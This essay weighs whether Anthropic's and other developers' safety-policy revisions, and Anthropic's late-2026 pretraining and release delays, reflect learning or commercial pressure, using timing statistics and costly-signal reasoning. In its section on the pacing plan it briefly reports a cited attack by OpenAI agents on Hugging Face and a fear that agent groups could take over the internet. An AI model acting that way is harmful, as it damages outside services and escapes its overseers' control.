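| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Mixed | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 52 |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Weaker | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Mostly weaker | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 51 |
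| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Mostly weaker | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 14 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Stronger | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 29 |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Mixed | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 2 |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Mixed | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | 55 |

Suppose a company launches a model every 60 days and revises its policy on random days. Each revision has a 14/60, or 23%, chance of falling in the two weeks before a launch and looking suspicious. Over eight revisions, the chance of at least one such coincidence is 88% (1 − (46/60)⁸), so a critic who looks for one will probably find it.

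The 2% chance given earlier for version 2.2 is much lower because it covers only the eight days before one particular launch. That calculation is right if there is a reason besides the date to pick out that launch, and here there was one, because Opus 4 was the first model to which the narrowed security standard applied.

Four of Anthropic's eight revisions came in the 14 days before a major launch. Chance alone would put about two there, and four or more about 9% of the time. But these figures assume that launches were evenly spaced, and Anthropic's were not. In the second quarter of 2026 it released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and then, on 9 June, Fable 5, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The two weeks before each of these launches cover 40 of the quarter's 91 days, or 44%. Two of the quarter's three revisions fell on those days, and at that rate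 two or more would do so by chance 41% of the time.

The result also depends on which launches an analyst counts as close to a revision. OpenAI adopted version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3. If launches shortly before a revision count too, the chance of a coincidence doubles to 47%. An analyst should therefore choose the window before looking at the dates.

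Some changes don't appear in official version dates. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file without giving it a new version number. By 28 March 2025, Meta had made such an edit, so that its framework still covered models that exceed the abilities of existing ones but no longer covered those that only match them. Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. Here too, the date alone proves little, but it would matter much more if Meta had judged that Llama 4 matched other models without exceeding them, because the edit would then have removed Llama 4 from the framework's scope.

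Even if revisions clearly clustered before launches, that would show only that the two are connected. To find out whether information or commercial stakes explain the connection, an analyst needs cases where the stakes were high but there was little new information, or the reverse.

### Events that change only one of the two

A large funding round raises a company's commercial stakes but gives its staff no new information about biological weapons. An outside laboratory trial may give them a lot, and it ends when the laboratory work is done, regardless of the company's sales plans. If a developer tends to weaken clauses after funding rounds but not after studies, pressure is the better explanation, while the reverse pattern is better explained by learning.

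One event of this kind could provide stronger evidence than a launch date. As an invented example, suppose developers weaken an important clause in 10% of ordinary two-month periods, and those that respond to pressure do so in 40% of the two-month periods after a large round. A weakening after a round would then favour pressure by 4 to 1, compared with only 4 to 3 for a weakening in the month of a launch in the earlier example. No weakening after a round would count against pressure by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1.

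Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy followed the company's February funding round by twelve days, but it is a poor case for separating information from stakes by timing. Holden Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the round cannot have produced the idea, though it may have affected the final approval.

A RAND study may have given Anthropic new information that led it to drop its commitment to pause training. The study reported in May 2024 that protection against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible, and Anthropic later cited this finding as a reason for version 3.0 of its policy. But Anthropic revised the policy three times in the year after the study appeared, and version 2.2 still required it to pause training if its security fell short. The study alone was evidently not enough to make the company drop the pause. The additional reason could have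 been another lesson or a higher cost of pausing.

Version 3.0 gave other developers no new information about what their own models could do, but it made weakening a policy less embarrassing. GovAI feared that they would use it as an excuse. By Zhu's count, 75 of the 100 changes that developers other than Anthropic made to existing commitments before 24 February 2026 weakened them. After that date, 52 of 89 did (58%). Meta and Google DeepMind, the first to revise their policies then, each strengthened more commitments than they weakened. So there is no sign yet of a rush to follow Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because the two groups contain different companies and some of the later revisions were probably well under way by February.

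The main flaw in this test is that few events change only a company's information or only its commercial stakes. Staff may discover a problem while preparing answers to investors' questions before a funding round, and the funding also pays for more testing. A company that commissions a trial decides when it begins and may decide when to publish it. Slow procedures also make revisions harder to match to events. If a major rewrite takes a year, half a dozen funding rounds, launches and studies may fall between the first draft and the final vote, and an analyst could link the revision to any of them.

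### Binding and slack clauses

Clauses changed in the same revision share a date, a set of authors and a commercial situation, but they differ in whether they would delay the next launch. Those that would are binding, and the rest are slack. A developer under commercial pressure would probably weaken binding clauses much more often than slack ones. If it had learned something general, for example that its policy is too rigid, it would probably weaken both kinds.

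Version 3.0 weakened so many commitments that the binding ones can account for only a small part of the changes. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the previous version and found that Anthropic had weakened, removed or moved 56 of them (81%). Even if ten of the 69 were binding and Anthropic changed all ten, it would still have changed 46 of the other 59 (78%). Some of the changed commitments took little effort to keep, such as maintaining a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also moved its commitments on security audits into its Frontier Compliance Framework, where they hardly hinder a launch.

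Pressure over a few clauses could still have started the rewrite. Once staff decide to replace a whole document, they also change many clauses that nobody was worried about.

What Anthropic kept and what it gave up fits pressure better. It promised to maintain the ASL-3 protections it had already built, and it turned the stronger protections for later models into recommendations. Karnofsky writes that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of models crossing the higher thresholds within two years, and he thought those protections could not be ready by then without a pause. So Anthropic kept the promises it was already meeting and dropped those that would have been hardest to meet. But a company would also do this if it had discovered that the later protections were infeasible.

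Version 2.2 allows a closer comparison because two standards, one on misuse by customers and one on theft of the model, were about to apply to Opus 4 for the first time. Anthropic narrowed only the theft standard. The misuse standard was expensive too. According to Karnofsky, it took work from many departments and its false alarms caused trouble for customers. A company that simply wanted to save money had reason to loosen both.

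The launch schedule may have influenced Anthropic's change to the security clause. Some people at the company had understood the standard to require protection even against skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights. Karnofsky thinks that goal would have been unrealistic in the time the company turned out to have. He does not say that Anthropic changed the clause for this reason, but his remark makes it more likely that the schedule mattered.

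Unfortunately, developers also learn most about the clauses that are about to bind. Suppose staff closely examine 80% of binding clauses and 20% of slack ones, and find that half of the clauses they examine are too strict. They will then weaken 40% of the binding clauses and only 10% of the slack ones, even if they ignore revenue. By trying to follow its old testing schedule, Anthropic learned both that the schedule was hard to meet and that it was flawed. When the company missed its three-month deadline, it reported that the extra days had improved the tests.

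An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing clauses that staff had used equally but that take different amounts of work to follow. In the review where Anthropic admitted the late tests, it also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic changed the rule about the schedule, which used a lot of staff time. For the missing techniques, which presumably took little work to add, it kept the rule and undertook to track the gaps and avoid them in future. Commercial pressure would lead to this difference, but an honest review could too, because a rushed schedule makes tests worse and better techniques improve them.

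### The lag between learning and acting

If new information causes a revision, the revision should follow about as quickly as the company usually makes changes of that size. If the company doesn't act on the information until the clause becomes expensive to follow, commercial pressure probably affected the timing.

Anthropic can make small changes quickly. It clarified the ambiguous threshold for AI research 37 days after publishing version 3.0. Large changes take far longer. Karnofsky began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it, and describes the process as long and laborious. The only earlier overhaul, version 2.0, came about thirteen months after the first policy, so a year is not unusual for an overhaul.

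This history is evidence against sudden causes such as the Pentagon's ultimatum. It also weakens one reason Anthropic gave in its announcement, that governments had been slow to act, since Karnofsky says the poor outlook for regulation was not recent news. That outlook may have been a necessary part of the case for version 3.0, but staff had known about it for a long time, so it cannot explain why the company acted in February 2026 and not a year earlier.

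Anthropic did learn more about the policy's flaws during that year. After more than nine months of further work on biological risk, including the laboratory trial, it was still unsure how dangerous its models were. Staff also began planning for the next level of safeguards and found its goals unworkable. But over the same months, the models were getting closer to the thresholds at which the old policy might have required a pause, so the policy was becoming more expensive to keep.

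Besides the lag before a revision, it matters how much longer the clause would have gone without restricting the company. A company that cared only about its business would keep a popular promise until just before it became a restriction. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when, by its own account, no model yet required a pause. Critics thought it should have waited, but dropping the promise early is mild evidence of learning, because the company lost some public trust before it had any sales to gain.

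Revising a policy early is only mild evidence of learning, because a company might also do it to protect its reputation. Karnofsky gives this as one of his reasons for acting early. He thought a change at the last possible moment could look much worse to other developers, and that this moment might come fairly soon.

Lags are hard to measure because it is hard to decide when a company learned something. Karnofsky was convinced in February 2025, but his colleagues may have needed another year of evidence. Or they may have resisted until they saw what the old promise would cost. Either way, the lag is twelve months. Dated drafts and comments would show which objections people dropped and when. If most of them did so after the laboratory trial, that would favour learning as the explanation, whereas doing so after a forecast of lost revenue would favour commercial pressure.

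### Whether a weakened clause comes back

Commercial pressure can pass, whereas a developer usually retains what it has learned. If a developer weakened a clause to meet a launch date, it could restore the clause after releasing the model. In the equation for revisions, R = cI + dS + w, if d is positive, a fall in stakes (S) should produce some tightening even if the developer learns nothing new.

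The insider exemption of May 2025 seems to suit this test. The deadline for Opus 4 passed on 22 May, and Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against sophisticated insiders. But version 2.2 stayed in force for 286 days, and the company never restored the old standard. Version 3.0 brought back protection against insiders in a different form. Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers guard against even malicious employees with the highest level of access, but only once models can automate research. The company does not promise to meet this standard unilaterally, but it plans to use AI to check its development records for worrying behaviour by insiders.

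This is consistent with the company's stated view that insider theft mattered little for 2025 models. It is also consistent with continuing commercial pressure, because Anthropic released three more models in the six months after Opus 4, and the old standard would have applied to any that needed ASL-3.

A cleaner break in commercial pressure came in June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. It began restoring Mythos to some US organisations on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. For the first two weeks, Anthropic could have promised to hold the models back without losing any sales, although the models were as dangerous as before. It did not tighten its policy in that time.

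Anthropic's next revision, version 3.4, came a week after Fable 5 returned. It loosened some requirements and tightened others. It narrowed the threshold for AI research and allowed Anthropic to share unredacted Risk Reports with as few as 200 employees, rather than, as before, with all staff who had regular clearance. But it also required the company to disclose publicly, at least in general terms, whenever it removed material from a report. We can learn little from the two-week gap in any case, because it was too short for most policy changes and Anthropic would have expected to sell the models again.

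The absence of a reversal is almost no evidence that a developer learned something. Suppose a developer that had weakened a clause under pressure would restore it within a year 20% of the time, and one that had learned something would do so 5% of the time, perhaps because of newer evidence. A restored clause would then favour pressure by 4 to 1, while a clause that stayed weak for the year would favour learning by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.95 to 0.8). Companies have little reason to restore a promise that was inconvenient once and may be again, and even less if critics treat restoring it as an admission that they gave in to pressure.

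Counting strengthened clauses cannot replace this test. Google DeepMind weakened seventeen commitments in version 3.0 of its framework and strengthened ten in version 3.1, seven months later. The later changes would be a reversal only if the ten included some of the seventeen, so an analyst has to follow individual clauses through several versions.

### Criteria stated in advance

All four tests rely on whatever evidence happens to exist. Developers could create better evidence by stating beforehand what would justify a revision. For example, a developer might state in its policy that it will lengthen its testing interval if outside reviewers find that the schedule has reduced the quality of two rounds in a row. If it later lengthens the interval, anyone can check whether reviewers made that finding.

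Such a criterion helps because the developer chooses it before knowing when the clause will become expensive. Suppose a developer that had learned something would meet its published criterion 70% of the time, because some lessons can't be foreseen, and a developer under pressure would meet it 20% of the time. Someone who started at even odds would then put the probability that the developer had learned something at 78% if it met the criterion and 27% if it didn't. In the earlier example, a developer's own statement that it had learned something raised the probability only to 56%.

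A company could undermine this by choosing criteria it was sure to meet, such as "if our understanding of the risk improves". Each criterion has to specify an observation that might not occur, and preferably someone outside the company to judge whether it has. A developer that discovers an unforeseen flaw should still be able to fix it, but it would have to say openly that it was acting outside its criteria, so outsiders would know to ask for more evidence.

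### Notice periods

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a new version by the day that version takes effect, so it need not give any advance notice. Ryan Greenblatt, who criticised version 2.2, argued that much of the value of a safety policy comes from letting people comment in advance and press for improvements. A last-minute change may not leave them enough time to understand it before it matters. He proposed a norm against substantially weakening a policy just as it is about to apply. A reasonable company might sometimes break the norm, but others should count this somewhat against it, particularly if it doesn't give a satisfactory explanation.

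A notice period would also make it easier to tell learning from commercial pressure, because a company could no longer suddenly revise its policy to keep a launch date. With 30 days' notice, version 2.2 would have taken effect on 13 June 2025, 22 days after Opus 4 came out. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard, use temporary measures, delay the launch or openly break its policy, and outsiders could have learned something about its priorities from its choice. Version 3.0 would still have taken effect three weeks before Opus 4.7 came out. Thirty days' notice therefore prevents last-minute changes but does little about pressure that a company can foresee.

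The argument against delay is that developers often know most at the last minute. A participant in the discussion of version 2.2 pointed out that a risk nobody understands well in advance may become clearer only as the decision approaches, so an unbiased company would sometimes lower its standard just before applying it. He accepted that a biased company would do the same and that outsiders would struggle to tell the two apart. He was fairly sympathetic to Greenblatt's reply and suggested that policies should specify a public comment period, since even a short one could be somewhat useful.

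Karnofsky's experience is another argument against delay. He thinks there should be some friction in changing a safety policy, but less than he met with version 3.0. A bad rule keeps doing harm during a notice period, for instance by taking staff away from more important safety work. But thirty days would have added little to a process that took a year. The delay would matter more for small corrections, such as the clarification in version 3.1, which took 37 days and could have taken nearly twice as long with a notice period.

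Advance notice could apply only to changes that weaken a policy, so that a company could still tighten its safeguards on the day it discovered a new danger. It would be difficult to decide which changes count as weakening. Anthropic called its revised biological threshold a clarification, while Mowshowitz called it a weakening. An outside body would probably have to settle such disputes.

For real emergencies, a policy could allow a temporary exemption that takes effect at once and expires after, say, 90 days. If Anthropic had used one on 14 May 2025 to exempt itself from protecting against sophisticated insiders, the old standard would have returned on 12 August, nearly three months after Opus 4 went on sale, unless the company had argued for the exemption again. A company that only needed the exemption to make its launch date could let it lapse, while one that had learned that insider theft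 mattered little would have had time to publish its analysis.

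## Decisions that cost the developer money

A developer's motive is easiest to see when new evidence of danger favours restraint and its commercial interests favour speed. Anthropic was in roughly this position in late 2026, when it had new evidence of danger and was selling shares to the public for the first time. It still delayed both the release and the training of new models. How strongly the delays count as evidence of its motives depends on what they cost and what the company got in return.

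### When restraint is informative

Let C be the cost of an act of restraint, B the commercial benefit it brings, such as a better reputation, and V the value the developer places on reducing the risk for its own sake. The developer will hold back if B + V is greater than C. A developer moved only by commercial interest has a V of zero, so it will hold back only if B alone is greater than C. Restraint therefore separates the two kinds of developer only when:

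B < C < B + V

Economists call an act like this a costly signal. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can show that an applicant is able even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able people would find the work too hard to be worth the higher salary. Similarly, a delay is good evidence of concern about danger only if a company interested only in profit would have found it too expensive, even after counting what it gains by looking careful.

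Suppose a delay costs a developer $500 million and brings in $300 million of business from customers who prefer cautious suppliers. A purely commercial developer would not delay, while one that valued the lower risk at more than $200 million would. If the delay brought in $600 million, both would delay.

Outsiders rarely know these amounts. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a delay would pay for itself, and that a developer with new evidence of danger would delay 75% of the time. The delay then favours learning over commercial pressure by 2.5 to 1, which raises a 50% probability of learning to 71%. If they think there is a 60% chance that the delay would pay for itself, the probability rises only to 56%.

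A decision that costs the developer money also has to reduce the danger to count as evidence of learning. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) complained in September that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was very worried about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Delaying the IPO would have been expensive, but it would not have made any existing model safer. A developer that had learned of a danger might well have gone ahead with the IPO, so doing so is weak evidence against Amodei's sincerity. Karpf also argues more broadly that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest cannot be aligned, so the public can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. He may be right even if a particular delay was sincere.

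### The plan and the threshold finding

In September, Amodei (2026) described the new evidence of danger in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. The essay itself cost his company little money, because it mostly called for coordinated slowing, which he thought would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

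Anthropic's next step also cost it little. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), a company roadmap of 19 October set a target date for publishing a framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic thought that policies against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the speed of research. It promised to explain why if it decides not to publish the framework. A purely commercial company could easily make this promise, since it doesn't commit Anthropic to any particular speed. The framework would be better evidence if it named a condition under which Anthropic would slow down while its rivals carried on.

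On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it also dropped a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement of the finding in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

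The law gave Anthropic a strong reason to tell investors about the finding. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company if its registration statement left out a material fact it should have included, without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The offering raised $81 billion. If news of an undisclosed finding had later cut 5% off the value of those shares, the claims could have reached about $4 billion. METR had reported on 5 November that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, so investors could have argued that the company knew of the possibility.

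Liability better explains why Anthropic disclosed the finding than why it reached it. Anthropic had a defensible reason to wait, because most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not crossed the threshold by July. It could have kept saying that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for as long as it believed this. But lawyers preparing the prospectus may have pressed staff to settle a question that staff would otherwise have left open, and some investors may have liked the news.

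The finding also required little of Anthropic. It comes with goals such as recording critical development work and studying stronger security, but no automatic halt. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its promise to delay while clearly ahead of competitors applies only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. This fits Holden Karnofsky's view that developers admit danger more readily when the admission has mild consequences. The finding is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if the consequences were severe.

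### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced more expensive decisions on 30 November, eleven days after trading began. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a full stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argued that the field had to slow down enough to proceed safely. Anthropic had taken several separate steps.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | What has to happen first |
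|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | No date given | Anthropic improves the classifiers that detect misuse |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | More testing, with stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety and security |
| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment | The waiting period ends |

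Some news reports confused the pause in public releases with the six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied the six weeks to the public release, but the passage he quotes from the essay gives no end date for that pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the release pause for CNN. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the training delay does not affect the models already on sale.

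Anthropic pushed back some launches after finding that its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. If the account is accurate, this is what learning should look like, because the company found a weakness in a safeguard and waited for a better one.

Amodei gave a more general reason for the training delay. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that the company would extend the delay if its progress by January was unsatisfactory.

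Anthropic decides whether its own classifiers, security and alignment are good enough. It could therefore end either of the two delays by improving its safeguards or by lowering its standard, and outsiders might not be able to tell which it had done. The independent evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture now working inside the company could help if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

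### The price of waiting

Amodei has not put a figure on the lost sales. Customers can still buy existing models while a release is paused, so the company loses only the extra sales the new model would bring. If a hypothetical new model would raise sales by 10%, a two-month pause would lose the company about 1.7% of a year's sales, plus later purchases by any customers who leave for a rival.

The training delay weakens Anthropic's position against its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to recover "some (but far from all)" of the delay, according to Slashdot's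 *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). If that research recovered two weeks, a company with a three-month lead would lose a little under a third of it.

Moving staff may be a more convincing sacrifice than delaying a release, because a company might have delayed the release anyway, but it gives up capacity when it takes people off its next product. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

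The 14-day wait costs Anthropic much less. Amodei suggests that the law should require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve its successors, so Anthropic's own wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one he suggests for everyone. One would expect this from a company that worries about danger but is unwilling to fall far behind its rivals to reduce it.

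Others have asked for much longer delays. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked all labs in an open letter to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This lesson about the value of time would explain his change of mind, but Anthropic can also afford a delay much more easily than it could in 2023.

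The delay lasted only six weeks, which limits what it shows about earlier decisions. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old commitment could have forced it to pause for years, and even a one-year pause would last almost nine times as long. A company could care enough about danger to give up six weeks and still have dropped the old commitment in February because it was too expensive.

### What Anthropic stood to gain

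Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45. This added about $190 billion to the company's market value, which reached $1.42 trillion (정, 2026, *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*). A purely commercial company would also have chosen the delays if its executives had expected them to cause anything like this rise.

The rise is poor evidence that they expected it, or that the delays caused it. The Korean report also attributes it to bargain hunting, since the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before. Technology shares generally rose that day, with Alphabet up 7.4%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) notes that Anthropic's shares had already risen about 11% the previous Friday. Reuters also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which may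 have impressed investors.

Anthropic waited until after the offering to announce the delays, so the announcement could not lower the price at which it sold its shares. Amodei says only that the company made the decision on training "recently". A dated record would show whether the decision came before 19 November, while investors were still deciding whether to buy.

Anthropic needed to improve its reputation. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build ever more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months.

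A reputation for caution also helps Anthropic hire. Amodei writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* reports that over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. A company that ignored its employees' concern about speed might lose staff it could not easily replace. In that case commercial pressure favours restraint, so a decision to hold back again fits both learning and commercial pressure. Even if the staff are responding to real evidence of danger, the company could be responding only to the risk that they will leave.

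The delays may also give Anthropic more influence over regulation. In the same essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that has already accepted a delay can more credibly ask Congress to impose one on its competitors. But some of Amodei's proposals would leave Anthropic more exposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as opposing any weakening of AI companies' existing liability for harm, and as saying that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but is less impressed by Anthropic's claim to have repeatedly given up revenue for its mission.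 He says the company sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

Scarce computing capacity is another possible motive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would now, as part of a natural cycle, spend its computing power on later stages of training. The company could also use the spare chips to serve paying customers. Either use would make the delay cheaper, but the commenter offered no evidence for the suggestion. Records of how Anthropic used the chips reserved for pretraining between November and January would show whether it did either.

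Someone who takes these motives seriously might put the chance that the delays would pay for themselves at 50%, instead of the 30% in the earlier example. With the other figure unchanged, the delays would favour learning by 1.5 to 1, raising a 50% probability of learning to 60%. The staff transfers and the stated fault in the classifiers are reasons to go somewhat higher.

### Cheaper and compulsory restraint

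Anthropic had already tightened its policy in version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, which gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power over external review. The change cost almost nothing at the time, so the company could have made it for the sake of appearances. It could cost money later if a review that executives would have preferred to avoid criticised the company just before a launch. Giving up this control is slightly better evidence than a promise to be careful, and it will be stronger evidence if the Trust uses its power against the company's wishes.

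OpenAI has agreed to keep paying for its new monitoring, but only after the Hugging Face breach, and a purely commercial company would also pay to prevent another one. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that safety problems had forced OpenAI to slow down about as much as Anthropic, but gave no source. If that is true, Anthropic lost less than six weeks of ground to OpenAI by waiting.

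Google DeepMind has tightened its safety policy mainly on paper. Stricter wording, such as that in version 3.1 of its framework, and public support for a slowdown cost a company little until it has to delay a launch because of them.

Restraint ordered by a government is almost no evidence of motive, because a company worried about safety and a purely commercial one would both obey. Anthropic lost sales when a government order led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it had not chosen to give up those sales for safety. The order also makes the November release pause harder to interpret, because a company that has already had to withdraw its best models has a commercial reason not to release another one with weak safeguards.
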